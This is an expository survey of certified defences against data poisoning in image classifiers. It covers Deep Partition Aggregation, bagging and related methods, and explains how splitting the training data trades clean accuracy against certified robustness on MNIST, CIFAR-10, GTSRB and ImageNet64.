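# Accuracy loss from data splitting in certified poisoning defences, and base learners that need less data

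## How does a vote among models trained on separate data certify a prediction?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier, for example, learns from a training set of images labelled "cat" or "stop sign". Developers often gather these images from users or the open web, where nobody can vouch for every item. An attacker who adds, removes or alters some of them can lower the model's overall accuracy or make it misclassify a chosen image. In a variant called a backdoor attack, the model learns from the poisoned data to associate a small pattern with a label the attacker has chosen, and the attacker then adds that pattern to the test image.

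Many defences filter out suspicious examples or train in a way that reduces the effect of known attacks. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) points out that attackers who know the defence often break it. A certified defence instead gives each prediction a number, called the certified size, and proves that no attack of that size or smaller can change the prediction. One family of certified defences gets its proof from a vote. It spreads the training data over many models, so that any one poisoned example reaches only a few of them, and returns the answer with the most votes.

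### What the attacker may do

A certificate holds only against a stated kind of attacker. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, consider two kinds. In general poisoning, the attacker may insert any examples and remove existing ones, and the attack size is the total number of insertions and removals. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may end up in a different part of the training data from the original and so affect two models.

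Label flipping assumes a much weaker attacker, who changes labels but not images, and each flipped label counts as one change. The assumption fits a developer who took the photographs itself and paid strangers to label them, but it fits poorly if the images also came from strangers. Because the images are assumed to be untouched, every model can learn from all of them without their labels, which is how SS-DPA, the semi-supervised form of the defence, works.

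### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), Levine and Feizi's defence against general poisoning, splits a training set of N examples into k disjoint partitions with an average of n = N/k examples each. A hash function, meaning a fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number, assigns each example to a partition. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and keep the remainder. With k = 50, an image whose pixels sum to 104,327 leaves a remainder of 27 and goes to partition 27.

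The base learner, usually the training procedure for a neural network, then produces one base classifier from each partition. It must be deterministic, meaning that the same partition always yields the same classifier. Ordinary network training starts from random weights and reads the data in random order, so Levine and Feizi sort each partition before training and fix the seed of the random-number generator. They give every partition a different seed because base classifiers that share a seed tend to make the same mistakes. At test time, all k base classifiers label the new image, and DPA returns the class with the most votes, breaking ties in favour of the class with the lower index.

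The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned examples to partitions in rotation, following their order in the file, an attacker who inserted one image at the top would shift every later image into the next partition and change all k base classifiers. A rule that depends on the size of the training set has the same flaw. When each example's partition depends only on its own content, adding, deleting or reordering examples does not move the others. The pixel sum also ignores the label, so an example with a flipped label stays in its partition, and a certificate against label flips alone can count each flip once.

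An attacker who knows the hash might craft images to land in a chosen partition. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, think other researchers have overestimated how easy this is, and they replace the plain pixel sum with a randomly weighted one that is harder to manipulate. This change doesn't affect the certificate, because the proof already assumes the best placement for the attacker, with every poisoned example in a different partition. Two poisoned examples in the same partition can change only one vote.

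### The certificate and its proof

Write $V_c$ for the number of votes that the winning class c receives on a test image x, and $V_{c'}$ for the votes of any other class. The certified size is

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{V_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(V_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

or, in words, half the gap between the winner and the runner-up, rounded down. The gap is the vote margin. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ equals one when the rival has the lower class index and would therefore win a tie, and zero otherwise.

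Inserting or removing one example changes only one of the k partitions. The base learner is deterministic, so it returns the same classifiers for the other k − 1 partitions, and at most one vote changes. One changed vote narrows the gap between the winner and a rival by at most two, which happens when the vote moves from the winner to that rival. So ρ insertions or removals narrow the gap by at most 2ρ. By the formula, this is too little to put any rival ahead or to give it a tie that it would win.

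In a vote among k = 50 models, 30 might choose "truck", 12 "car" and the other 8 various other classes. Changing nine votes can at worst tie "truck" and "car" at 21. Ties go to the class with the lower index. If that is "truck", the certified size is 9. If it is "car", nine changes can flip the prediction, and the formula gives (30 − 13)/2 = 8.5, which rounds down to 8. A certified size of 9 covers nine inserted images but only four altered ones, because altering an image counts as one removal and one insertion.

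The guarantee is that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a vote that is wrong on clean data can still have a large certificate. The theorem also treats the two training sets alike, so a defender whose training set may already be poisoned can compute ρ from its votes. If the attacker made at most ρ changes, the clean set would have given the same prediction.

### Why the certified size cannot exceed k/2

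With k votes in total, the margin is at most k, when every base classifier agrees, so the largest possible certified size is k/2. Fifty partitions can never certify more than 25 changes, however good the models are. A better formula can't raise this limit unless it assumes something about the base learner. If one poisoned example can change a base classifier arbitrarily, an attacker with slightly more than k/2 poisoned examples can control a majority of the votes.

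The assumption that one poisoned example can change a base classifier's vote is pessimistic. Wang and Feizi attacked DPA with 32 poisoned images, each carrying a large black patch, among more than a million training images. A single model gave the attacker's label to 70.27% of patched test images, while a vote of 16 models, which can certify a prediction against at most 8 changes, did so for 22.51%. This suggests that changing a base classifier's vote often takes more than one poisoned example, although resistance to one simple attack doesn't prove resistance to others.

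For label flips, a defender can use this slack in the proof. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) computes how many flips it takes to move each base classifier's vote to each other class, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it certifies a median of 219 label flips with only 10 partitions, where counting votes alone could never certify more than 5. The result depends on mathematically tractable base classifiers, which are idealised networks of infinite width with strong regularisation, applied to image features learned without labels. It does not extend to inserted images, and k/2 remains the working limit for general poisoning of ordinary deep networks.

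### Bagging

Jia and colleagues reach a similar guarantee by way of bagging, an old technique for combining models. Each base classifier learns from m examples that the defender draws at random, with replacement, from the whole training set. The draws for different classifiers may overlap, so one poisoned example can reach several of them, but when m is small most classifiers never see it. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that a base classifier trained on a random draw votes for the winner and for the runner-up. If the attacker modifies r examples, the prediction stands (leaving aside a tiny rounding term) as long as

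$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{r}{N}\right)^m\right]$$

The bracketed term is the chance that a draw contains at least one modified example. As in DPA, each contaminated model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the rival, but the condition uses the probability of contamination instead of a count of contaminated models. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with m = 100 and r = 100, this chance is about 15%, so the winner has to lead by about 31 percentage points.

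Nobody can train a model on every possible draw, so Jia and colleagues train B = 1,000 base classifiers and put cautious statistical bounds on $p_1$ and $p_2$. The method abstains when the bounds fail to separate the two classes. The certificates for the whole test set are all correct with probability at least 1 − α, which is 99.9% at their setting. DPA's certificates have no such failure probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) adds that the 99.9% covers a test set of fixed size, so errors can accumulate in a system that keeps classifying new images. Unlike DPA, bagging allows a randomised base learner.

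Bagging and DPA also count poisoned examples differently. A modified example counts as one in Jia and colleagues' bagging method and as two in DPA, so a certified size of 9 covers nine altered images under bagging and four under DPA. An inserted example counts as one in both.

### How researchers score a certified vote

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly when no training data is poisoned. Certified accuracy at attack size r is the share that the vote both classifies correctly and certifies for at least r poisoned examples. It falls as r grows, and it is a worst-case measure because it lets the attacker use the full budget afresh on every test image, as Levine and Feizi note. It is therefore a loose lower bound on accuracy against an attacker who must poison the training set once to damage all predictions together. *What Distributions are Robust to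 Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) also makes this point.

Two numbers summarise the curve. The median certified size is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%, and it does not exist if clean accuracy is already below that. (Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over correctly classified images only, which makes it somewhat higher.) The average certified poisoning size, or ACPS, is the mean certified size over the correctly classified test images. Because ACPS leaves out every image the classifier gets wrong, a bad classifier can look very robust, so clean accuracy should be reported with it. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) uses ACPS and includes an example of this problem. On the photograph set STL10, a nearest-neighbour vote on raw pixels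 classified only 19.4% of images correctly but had an ACPS of 36.6, while bagging with a deep network classified 55.9% correctly and had an ACPS of 5.0.

Nearly all the measurements come from six image datasets. The training set sizes come from Levine and Feizi, Liu and colleagues, and Wang and Feizi.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training examples | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
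| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 912 |
| STL10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Small photographs of many kinds of object | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |
| ImageNet64 | ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 1,281 |

### More partitions, less data for each

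Two later methods get stronger certificates from the same votes without giving any base classifier more training data. Wang and colleagues put each example in several overlapping training subsets and tighten the bound using how those particular classifiers voted. This raises certified accuracy by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) holds a second round of voting between the two leading classes and gains up to 3 or 4 points over the schemes it modifies.

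Using more partitions raises the maximum number of changes the vote can certify against, but leaves each base classifier less training data. With N training examples split into k partitions, the maximum is k/2 and each classifier gets N/k examples. On CIFAR-10, 50 partitions give each classifier 1,000 images and a maximum of 25 changes. With 1,000 partitions, the maximum rises to 500, but each classifier gets only 50 images, about five per class. With less data, the classifiers are weaker and disagree more, which narrows the vote margin as a share of k, so the certificate may end up far below the maximum.

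Dividing the ceiling by the size of the training set gives (k/2)/N = 1/(2n), so the largest share of the data that DPA could certify against depends only on the average partition size, n. To certify against changes equal to 1% of the training set, partitions can hold at most 50 examples on average. That is five examples of each digit for MNIST and barely one of each sign for GTSRB. ImageNet64 has a thousand classes, so a base classifier would have no training examples for at least 95% of them.

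## How much accuracy is lost as the data are split further?

Levine and Feizi measured the accuracy loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They trained each base classifier from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the examples in one partition. At every k they used the same Network-in-Network model, a convolutional network from 2013. Earlier code for this network rescaled the images with constants computed over the whole training set, which would have let one poisoned image influence every classifier, so they computed the constants separately for each partition.

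In the table, base accuracy is the average accuracy of the k base classifiers, and the last column gives the k/2 limit.

| Dataset | k | Images per partition (n) | Images per class | Base accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified size | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 5 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 2 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
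| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 20 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 500 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 18 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 9 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |

On MNIST, reducing each partition from 50 images to 20 lowers the average base classifier's accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 50%, but lowers the vote's accuracy by only 2.5 points. The upper limit on the certified size rises by 900 changes, but the median certified size rises by only 61 because the weaker classifiers agree less often.

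On CIFAR-10, finer splitting lowers both accuracy and the median certified size. With 50 partitions, the vote is correct on half of the test images by a lead of at least 18 votes out of 50. With 250 partitions, that lead falls to 10 votes out of 250, so the vote certifies about half as many changes despite using five times as many classifiers. With 1,000 partitions, the vote is wrong on most test images, so it has no median certified size.

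Finer splits have an advantage that the median does not show. With 250 or 1,000 partitions, some images can be certified against more than 25 changes, which is impossible with 50. A defender who fears a large attack and can accept a certificate on a minority of images might still prefer the finer splits. Training them takes longer, however. Each CIFAR-10 network takes 1.49 minutes at k = 50 and 0.30 minutes at k = 1,000, so the total rises from about 75 minutes to five hours on one graphics processor.

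Levine and Feizi don't report results for a single network trained on each full dataset, so the table shows the loss from one split to the next but not the total loss. They also don't report the spread over repeated runs. In their appendix, training all the classifiers from the same random seed changed the vote's clean accuracy by less than one point in every row, which gives a rough idea of how much the figures can vary for reasons other than splitting. The drops on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are far larger than that.

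Uneven partitions explain a small part of the loss. The hash equalises partition sizes only on average. When the average is 20 images, about one partition in six has 15 or fewer by chance. A classifier usually loses more from five missing images than it gains from five extra ones, because accuracy rises steeply with the first images and then levels off. Under label flipping, the defender can sort the images and deal them out evenly. This raised base accuracy by 2 to 3 points on MNIST and by at most about half a point on the other two datasets. A defender against general poisoning can't do this, because one inserted image would shift others into different partitions.

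### The sudden fall on traffic signs

GTSRB behaves like an easy dataset at k = 50 but like a hard one at k = 100. Halving the partition size from 784 images to 392 lowers the vote's accuracy by 33 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a fivefold reduction, from 1,000 images to 200, lowers it by less than half as much.

Levine and Feizi suggest that lighting is the reason. The photographs range from very dark to very bright, and each partition has only about nine images of each sign, so it may have no dark example of one sign and no bright example of another. They tested this with histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values in each image so that dark and bright photographs look more alike. At k = 50, it raised base accuracy from 73.9% to 81.0%, clean accuracy from 89.2% to 91.8% and the median certified size from 20 to 23. The improvement was larger at k = 100, as expected if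 lighting is the reason, but k = 50 still gave higher accuracy and a larger median certified size.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a training recipe that works with 784 images and fails with 392 could produce a similar fall. SS-DPA, whose classifiers share features learned from all the images, shows no such fall at k = 100. Nine labels per class can therefore be enough, and the difficulty is in learning to recognise signs from only 392 photographs.

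### The loss against an undivided training set

Wang and Feizi provide the missing comparison with one model trained on all the data. They trained ResNet-50, a standard deep network for images, on ImageNet64. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the first guess is right, and top-100 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among the first 100 guesses. The "one network" columns give the accuracy of a single model trained on 1/k of the data.

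| k | Images per partition (n) | Top-1, one network | Top-1, vote | Top-100, one network | Top-100, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 52.5% | – | 97.0% | – |
| 3 | 427,056 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 320,292 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 85.7% | 92.0% |
| 7 | 183,024 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 81.2% | 88.7% |
| 9 | 142,352 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 80,073 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

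Even the mildest split, into three partitions, lowers top-1 accuracy from 52.5% to 35.9%, although each network still has about 427 images per class, more than four times as many as the CIFAR-10 networks had at k = 50. A vote among three networks can certify predictions against at most one change to the training set. With 16 partitions, the vote keeps about a third of the single model's accuracy and can certify predictions against at most eight changes among 1.28 million images. These accuracies are on clean data, and certified accuracy can only be lower.

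A network trained on a sixteenth of the data is 41.6 points less accurate than the one trained on all of it, and voting recovers only 7.4 of those points. On MNIST at k = 3,000, by contrast, the vote is 44 points more accurate than its average member. How much a vote can recover depends on whether its members make the same mistakes.

At k = 3, the vote adds only 3 points, less than at any other k, but this figure deserves caution. Three classifiers choosing among a thousand classes will often pick three different ones, and the class index then breaks the tie. A single network's accuracy also falls by 8.9 points between k = 3 and k = 4, where it loses a quarter of its data, but by only 5.5 points between k = 4 and k = 7, where it loses 43%. The single-network accuracy at k = 3 may therefore be high by chance.

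### Narrower networks and shorter training

The ImageNet64 loss comes from smaller networks as well as less data. To limit the total computation, Wang and Feizi reduced the networks' width (the number of features each layer computes) as k grew. The base width was 128 for the single model, 74 at k = 3 and 32 at k = 16.

They also trained a network of width 64, the width they used at k = 4, on the full dataset. It reached 50.7%, 1.8 points less than the network of width 128, whereas the vote at k = 4 was 20.5 points worse than the single model. The narrower networks therefore explain little of the loss at k = 4, unless width matters much more when data are scarce. There is no full-dataset result for the even narrower networks used at k = 7, 9 and 16, so their share of the loss is unknown.

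Shorter training may also explain some of the loss. Each network trains for 20 passes through its data, so if the batch size stays the same, a network with a sixteenth of the images gets a sixteenth of the weight updates. Training time per network fell from 5.3 hours to 0.2, roughly in line with fewer updates and a smaller network. More passes through each partition might recover some accuracy, but Wang and Feizi report no such test. Their figures are best read as the accuracy lost to splitting under a fixed amount of computing, which overstates the loss for a defender willing to use more.

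### Easy and hard tasks

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, and the first table has a row for each in which the base classifier is trained on 50 images. Its accuracy is 77.0% on MNIST's handwritten digits but 23.2% on CIFAR-10's photographs, where guessing would give 10%. Even with 1,000 photographs, it reaches only 56.4%. Handwritten digits are centred strokes on a plain background, while two photographs of a cat may differ in pose, colour and surroundings, so a network needs many more photographs before its accuracy levels off. Splitting the data reduces accuracy only slightly as long as each partition has roughly enough examples to reach that point, and much more when partitions are smaller.

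Wang and Feizi vary the difficulty in another way, by allowing more guesses on the same images with the same networks. For a top-100 result, each base classifier votes for its 100 best guesses, and the ensemble returns the 100 classes with the most votes. At k = 16, the ensemble keeps 35% of the single model's top-1 accuracy, 50% of its top-5, 66% of its top-20 and 86% of its top-100 accuracy. They conclude that voting preserves accuracy better on coarse tasks than on fine ones.

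The conclusion is reasonable, but the top-100 figures make the loss from splitting look smaller than it is. A fall in accuracy from 97.0% to 83.2% means the error rate rises from 3% to 17%, nearly six times as high. The losses in percentage points also don't shrink steadily as the task gets easier. At k = 16, the vote loses 34 points of top-1 accuracy but 39 points of top-3 accuracy. The DPA certificate also covers only the single winning class. One poisoned classifier could change all 100 of its votes, so a list of 100 guesses would need a separate proof.

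Top-100 accuracy is also an imperfect proxy for accuracy on a problem with few classes. Merging the thousand ImageNet classes into ten broad ones would give each partition a hundred times as many images per class. Testing on those ten classes would measure performance on practical coarse-grained tasks better than top-100 accuracy does.

### From-scratch baselines in 2025 and 2026

All these figures are historical baselines. The results in the first table come from a network design more than a decade old, and the ImageNet64 networks used a short training recipe from 2023. The voting methods are still the standard of comparison. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues called DPA and its successors from 2022 and 2023 the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

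Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains low even with those successors. DPA with 50 partitions certifies fewer than half of the test images against ten changes, or 0.02% of the training set. Even if the largest gains from the overlapping subsets of Wang and colleagues and the run-off vote of Rezaei and colleagues both applied in full at that attack size, the total would be about 57%. At attack sizes of 15 and above, a run-off among 50 ordinary DPA classifiers certifies more images than the overlapping scheme, which needs 32 times as much training.

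Bagging has the same trade-off, with the subsample size m in place of n. Levine and Feizi compared disjoint partitions with random subsets drawn without replacement, for a dataset the size of MNIST, with 50 labels per classifier and 200 flipped labels. The flips could affect 15.4% of the classifiers under random subsets and at most 16.7% under disjoint partitions, so letting the subsets overlap barely helps. Levine and Feizi note that earlier theory recommends giving each classifier half of the training set when only accuracy matters. But a single poisoned example would then affect half of the classifiers, which would make the certificate worthless.

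Recent papers still use plain bagging as a baseline. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train 10,000 classifiers on MNIST subsamples and 1,000 on CIFAR-10 subsamples. They add random noise to the images so that small alterations lose their effect. The noise lowers accuracy on clean data and helps only if the attacker can't change each image much. On MNIST, the advantage over bagging nearly vanishes once the attacker can move an image by a distance of 2, equivalent to turning four black pixels white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Against an attacker who can replace images freely, their certificate is the same as the 2020 certificate for bagging.

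Other researchers train one model on all the data and limit the influence of each example. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, certify a training method that caps each example's effect on every update and adds random noise. They compare it with DPA at k = 100 on CIFAR-10 and at k = 100, 150 and 200 on MNIST. The improvement they claim is over an earlier analysis of the same noisy training. Their MNIST comparison also uses rather few partitions. DPA with 200 partitions cannot certify against more than 100 changes, while Levine and Feizi certified half of the test digits against 509. The noise also reduces accuracy, and certification requires training many models to estimate the probabilities.

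Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, use neither voting nor noise. At each training step, they compute a range for every weight in the network that contains every value the permitted poisoning could produce. If every network within those ranges gives the same answer on a test image, the answer is certified. But the ranges widen as training goes on, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that an earlier version of the method became uninformative after a few steps, especially on tasks with more than two classes. Sosnin and colleagues consider their method complementary to partition voting and suggest combining the two.

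## How many partitions should the training set be cut into?

The best number of partitions depends on how fast the vote margin shrinks as the partitions get smaller. The certified size is about half the margin in votes, and the margin in votes is k times the margin as a share of all votes. Call that share Δ(n). For a given test image, it is the probability that a base classifier trained on n random examples votes for the winning class, minus the probability that it votes for the runner-up. If k is large and the hash spreads the examples evenly, the actual vote shares come close to these probabilities. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, therefore approximate the certified size as

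$$\rho(x) \approx \frac{k\,\Delta(n)}{2} = \frac{N\,\Delta(n)}{2n}$$

The training set size N is fixed, so the certified size depends on the ratio Δ(n)/n. Finer splitting lowers both Δ and n, and it helps only while Δ falls by a smaller proportion than n. Doubling the number of partitions, for example, halves n. The certified size then grows by a third if the margin share drops from 60% to 40%, but shrinks by a third if the share drops to 20%.

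On a graph of Δ against n, the ratio Δ/n is the slope of the line from the origin to a point on the curve, so the best partition size is where that line is steepest. The smallest partitions give the largest certificates when each extra example adds less to the margin than the one before. On hard tasks, however, the curve starts out nearly flat, because a network trained on two or three photographs of each animal does little better than guess. Partitions that small produce many votes that hardly favour any class.

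The formula is a planning tool. Once the base classifiers exist, the defender counts their votes and computes the exact certificate from them.

### The margin on three datasets

Multiplying the median certified sizes that Levine and Feizi measured by 2/k gives the approximate margin share of the median test image.

| Dataset | Change in k | n falls by a factor of | Margin share | Margin share falls by a factor of | Median certified size |
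|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 to 3,000 | 2.5 | 75% to 34% | 2.2 | 448 to 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 to 250 | 5 | 36% to 4% | 9 | 9 to 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 to 100 | 2 | 80% to 8% | 10 | 20 to 4 |

On CIFAR-10, using five times as many classifiers cuts the margin share to a ninth, so the certificate falls to five ninths of its previous size. On MNIST, using two and a half times as many classifiers reduces the margin share by slightly less than it reduces the partition size, so the certificate still grows, but only by 14%.

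Two measurements per dataset can't locate the peak. On MNIST, the median certified size may still be rising at k = 3,000, or it may already be falling. On CIFAR-10, the k/2 limit means that fewer than 18 classifiers cannot certify nine changes even if they all agree, so the best k for the median image probably lies between 18 and 250.

The best k also varies between test images, because an easy image may keep a wide margin at partition sizes where a hard one has none. Wang, Levine and Feizi give the example of handwritten digits, where a "1" is usually easier to learn than a "6", an "8" or a "9".

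A defender who cares about one attack size, r, can ignore the median and use the margin share an image needs, which is about 2r/k. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image against 20 changes requires a margin share of 80% at k = 50, 16% at k = 250 and 4% at k = 1,000. The best k for that attack size is the one at which the most images are classified correctly with at least the required margin.

### When a vote is more accurate than its members

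With many base classifiers voting, the class they choose most often for an image wins. It can win with a small share of the votes if the others are scattered. If 1,000 classifiers each have a 23% chance of being right on any image and spread their errors evenly over nine wrong classes, the true class gets about 230 votes and each wrong class about 86, so the vote is almost never wrong.

Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 classifiers at k = 1,000 are right 23.2% of the time on average, but their combined vote is right only 44.5% of the time, so the wrong votes must be concentrated on the same classes. The 23.2% is an average over images that most of the classifiers get right and images on which they share a mistake. For example, networks that have each seen only five pictures of cats may mostly mistake a cat in an unusual pose for a dog, and adding more networks of the same kind would only make the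 vote more certain to be "dog".

How much the base classifiers' errors overlap varies between tasks. On MNIST at k = 3,000, the average base classifier is right 49.5% of the time and the vote 93.4%. On CIFAR-10 at k = 50, the average base classifier is right 56.4% of the time, but the vote only 70.2%. The smaller number of voters explains little of this gap, since even 50 independent voters with 56.4% accuracy would almost always pick the right class. Levine and Feizi note that the vote would be nearly perfect if the errors were uncorrelated and the base classifiers were right more than half the time, but only as accurate as a single classifier if they all made the same errors.

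Voting can also add little accuracy because there are too few classifiers. On ImageNet64 at k = 16, a base classifier is right 10.9% of the time, so on average fewer than two of the 16 votes go to the true class, and two wrong votes that agree by chance can beat the true class. The small gain from voting there doesn't by itself show that the networks make the same mistakes.

The defender has some control over shared errors through the random seeds. Giving each partition its own seed made the vote slightly more accurate in all seven of Levine and Feizi's DPA settings. The clearest case is SS-DPA on MNIST with 3,000 partitions, where separate seeds lowered the average base classifier's accuracy from 59.3% to 57.7% but raised the vote's from 91.6% to 93.9%. Levine and Feizi suspect the gain comes from varying the random cropping of training images, which the seed controls. With so few images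 per partition, using the same cropping pattern in every partition could give all the networks the same bias.

Separate seeds can also shrink the certificate. In that MNIST case, they lowered the median certified size from 663 to 645. Classifiers that share a seed seem to agree more, whether they are right or wrong, which widens the margin on images the vote gets right.

### The data-to-complexity ratio

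Wang and Feizi propose a quick estimate of the largest number of partitions, k, that preserves accuracy. They divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples a single model needs to come near the target accuracy, and call the result the data-to-complexity ratio. If one model needs 1,000 images and the dataset has 50,000, the ratio is 50.

The estimate assumes that the vote is no more accurate than its members. Wang and Feizi call this assumption pessimistic but acceptable, because on ImageNet64 voting improved accuracy only slightly when the vote was highly accurate. With three partitions, for example, top-100 accuracy was 90.9% for one network and 92.7% for the vote. They conclude that an accurate vote needs reasonably accurate members in practice, although weak but diverse members could be enough in theory.

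The measurements show how pessimistic the estimate can be:

- On ImageNet64, a single network needs a quarter of the data to reach 24% top-1 accuracy, so the ratio is 4. The vote still reaches 23.6% with 9 partitions.
- On CIFAR-10, a single network needs about 1,000 images to reach 56%, so the ratio is about 50. The vote still reaches 55.7% with 250 partitions.
- On MNIST, a network trained on 50 digits reaches only 77%, so for a target of 93% the ratio must be below 1,200. The vote reaches 93.4% with 3,000 partitions.

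MNIST is also an exception to Wang and Feizi's conclusion, since its vote is very accurate even though the average member is wrong half the time. Their evidence comes from votes with at most 16 members, which can do little to average out scattered errors. The ratio works best as a cautious starting value for k, which can be raised if a trial vote is more accurate than its members.

It also covers only accuracy. With a ratio of 4 on ImageNet64, the vote can certify robustness to at most two changes among 1.28 million images, however well it preserves accuracy.

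### A procedure for choosing k

Wang and Feizi recommend training a few base models on small fractions of the data before training a whole ensemble. Recording these models' votes as well as their accuracy gives an estimate of the certified size.

1. Set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy. If there is a particular attack size r to withstand, rule out any k below 2r.
2. Choose several partition sizes, such as 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 200 images. At each size, train 10 or 20 models on separate random samples, each with its own seed.
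3. Have the models of each size vote on labelled images kept out of training. Plot the accuracy of the average model and of the vote against n. For every image, record the votes for the true class minus those for its strongest rival, as a share of all the votes.
4. Estimate the median certified size at each n by multiplying the median share by N/(2n), which is k/2. For a particular attack size, count the images whose share is at least 2r/k instead.
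5. Discard the partition sizes at which the vote falls below the accuracy floor, and choose the one with the best estimate among the rest.

In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results, only k = 50 of the three settings tested meets an accuracy floor of 60%, and it also has the largest median certified size. On MNIST, there is a trade-off between accuracy and certified size. A floor of 95% requires k = 1,200, while a floor of 93% also allows k = 3,000, which raises the median certified size by 61 changes.

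At Levine and Feizi's speed of 1.49 minutes per network, the trial takes about half an hour to train 20 CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images each. The margin among 20 voters changes in steps of 5 percentage points, so the trial can distinguish a typical margin of 36% from one of 4% but can't find the exact peak. It also tends to underestimate the margin, because with so few voters, chance clusters of wrong votes make the strongest rival class look stronger than it is. This bias is worst for small partitions, where the votes are most scattered.

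The DPA theorem assumes that k, the number of partitions, is fixed before the attacker acts. If the defender tunes k on data that the attacker may have altered, a few poisoned examples could change the choice from 50 partitions to 60. DPA assigns each example to a partition by dividing its hash value by k and taking the remainder, so this change would move most of the training set and could alter every base classifier. The defender should therefore tune on a small trusted set or a similar public dataset, and fix k before looking at the data to be defended. Samples drawn from a small trusted set will overlap, though, so the trial models will agree more than the real base classifiers would.

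Some defenders choose k by testing against a known attack instead. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports tests of different numbers of partitions with a fifth of the training data poisoned. More partitions lowered accuracy but also made the attacker less successful at causing chosen misclassifications. The researchers chose 15 partitions, which kept accuracy above 0.8, although the attack still sometimes succeeded. A vote among 15 models can certify at most seven changes, so this choice relies on measured resistance to one attack, and a different attack might require a different k.

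The margin formula also assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop this assumption for label flips, and on CIFAR-10 they certify up to 26.5% more flips in the median with 10 partitions than with 1,000. Larger partitions can then help both by increasing the margin share and by making each vote harder to change. Mohgaonkar and colleagues argue that strong certificates do not require heavy partitioning, though their comparison covers only label flips and idealised networks.

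### Subsample size in bagging

Bagging has no partitions, but the defender has to choose m, the number of examples in each random subsample. Solving the bagging condition for the number of modified examples r gives

$$r \approx N\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)^{1/m}\right] \approx \frac{N\,\Delta}{2m}$$

where Δ is now the margin share of classifiers trained on m examples. The last step is accurate for small margins and gives the DPA formula with m in place of n. For a unanimous vote, the exact expression is about 0.69N/m instead of 0.5N/m, because some of the poisoned examples land in subsamples that already contain another one.

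As m grows, the certified size should therefore rise and then fall, as it does with n. Liu and colleagues observed this on STL10, using linear classifiers trained on features from a pretrained encoder. Clean accuracy kept rising with m, but the average certified poisoning size (ACPS) rose and then fell, because the base classifiers were too inaccurate at small m and too many subsamples could contain a poisoned example at large m. Jia and colleagues found the same tradeoff on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a larger m raised accuracy without poisoning but made certified accuracy drop faster as the attack grew. Their default m was 30 examples for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

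Narrow vote margins weaken bagging's guarantees more than DPA's, because bagging estimates the vote shares from a limited number of classifiers. In Jia and colleagues' setting, with B = 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 test images and 99.9% confidence for all the images together, a lead of 350 votes to 200 is too small for the statistical bounds to separate the two classes, so the method abstains. DPA could certify about 75 changes with the same votes. A defender who wants very small subsamples must therefore train many more classifiers or choose a larger m than the formula suggests.

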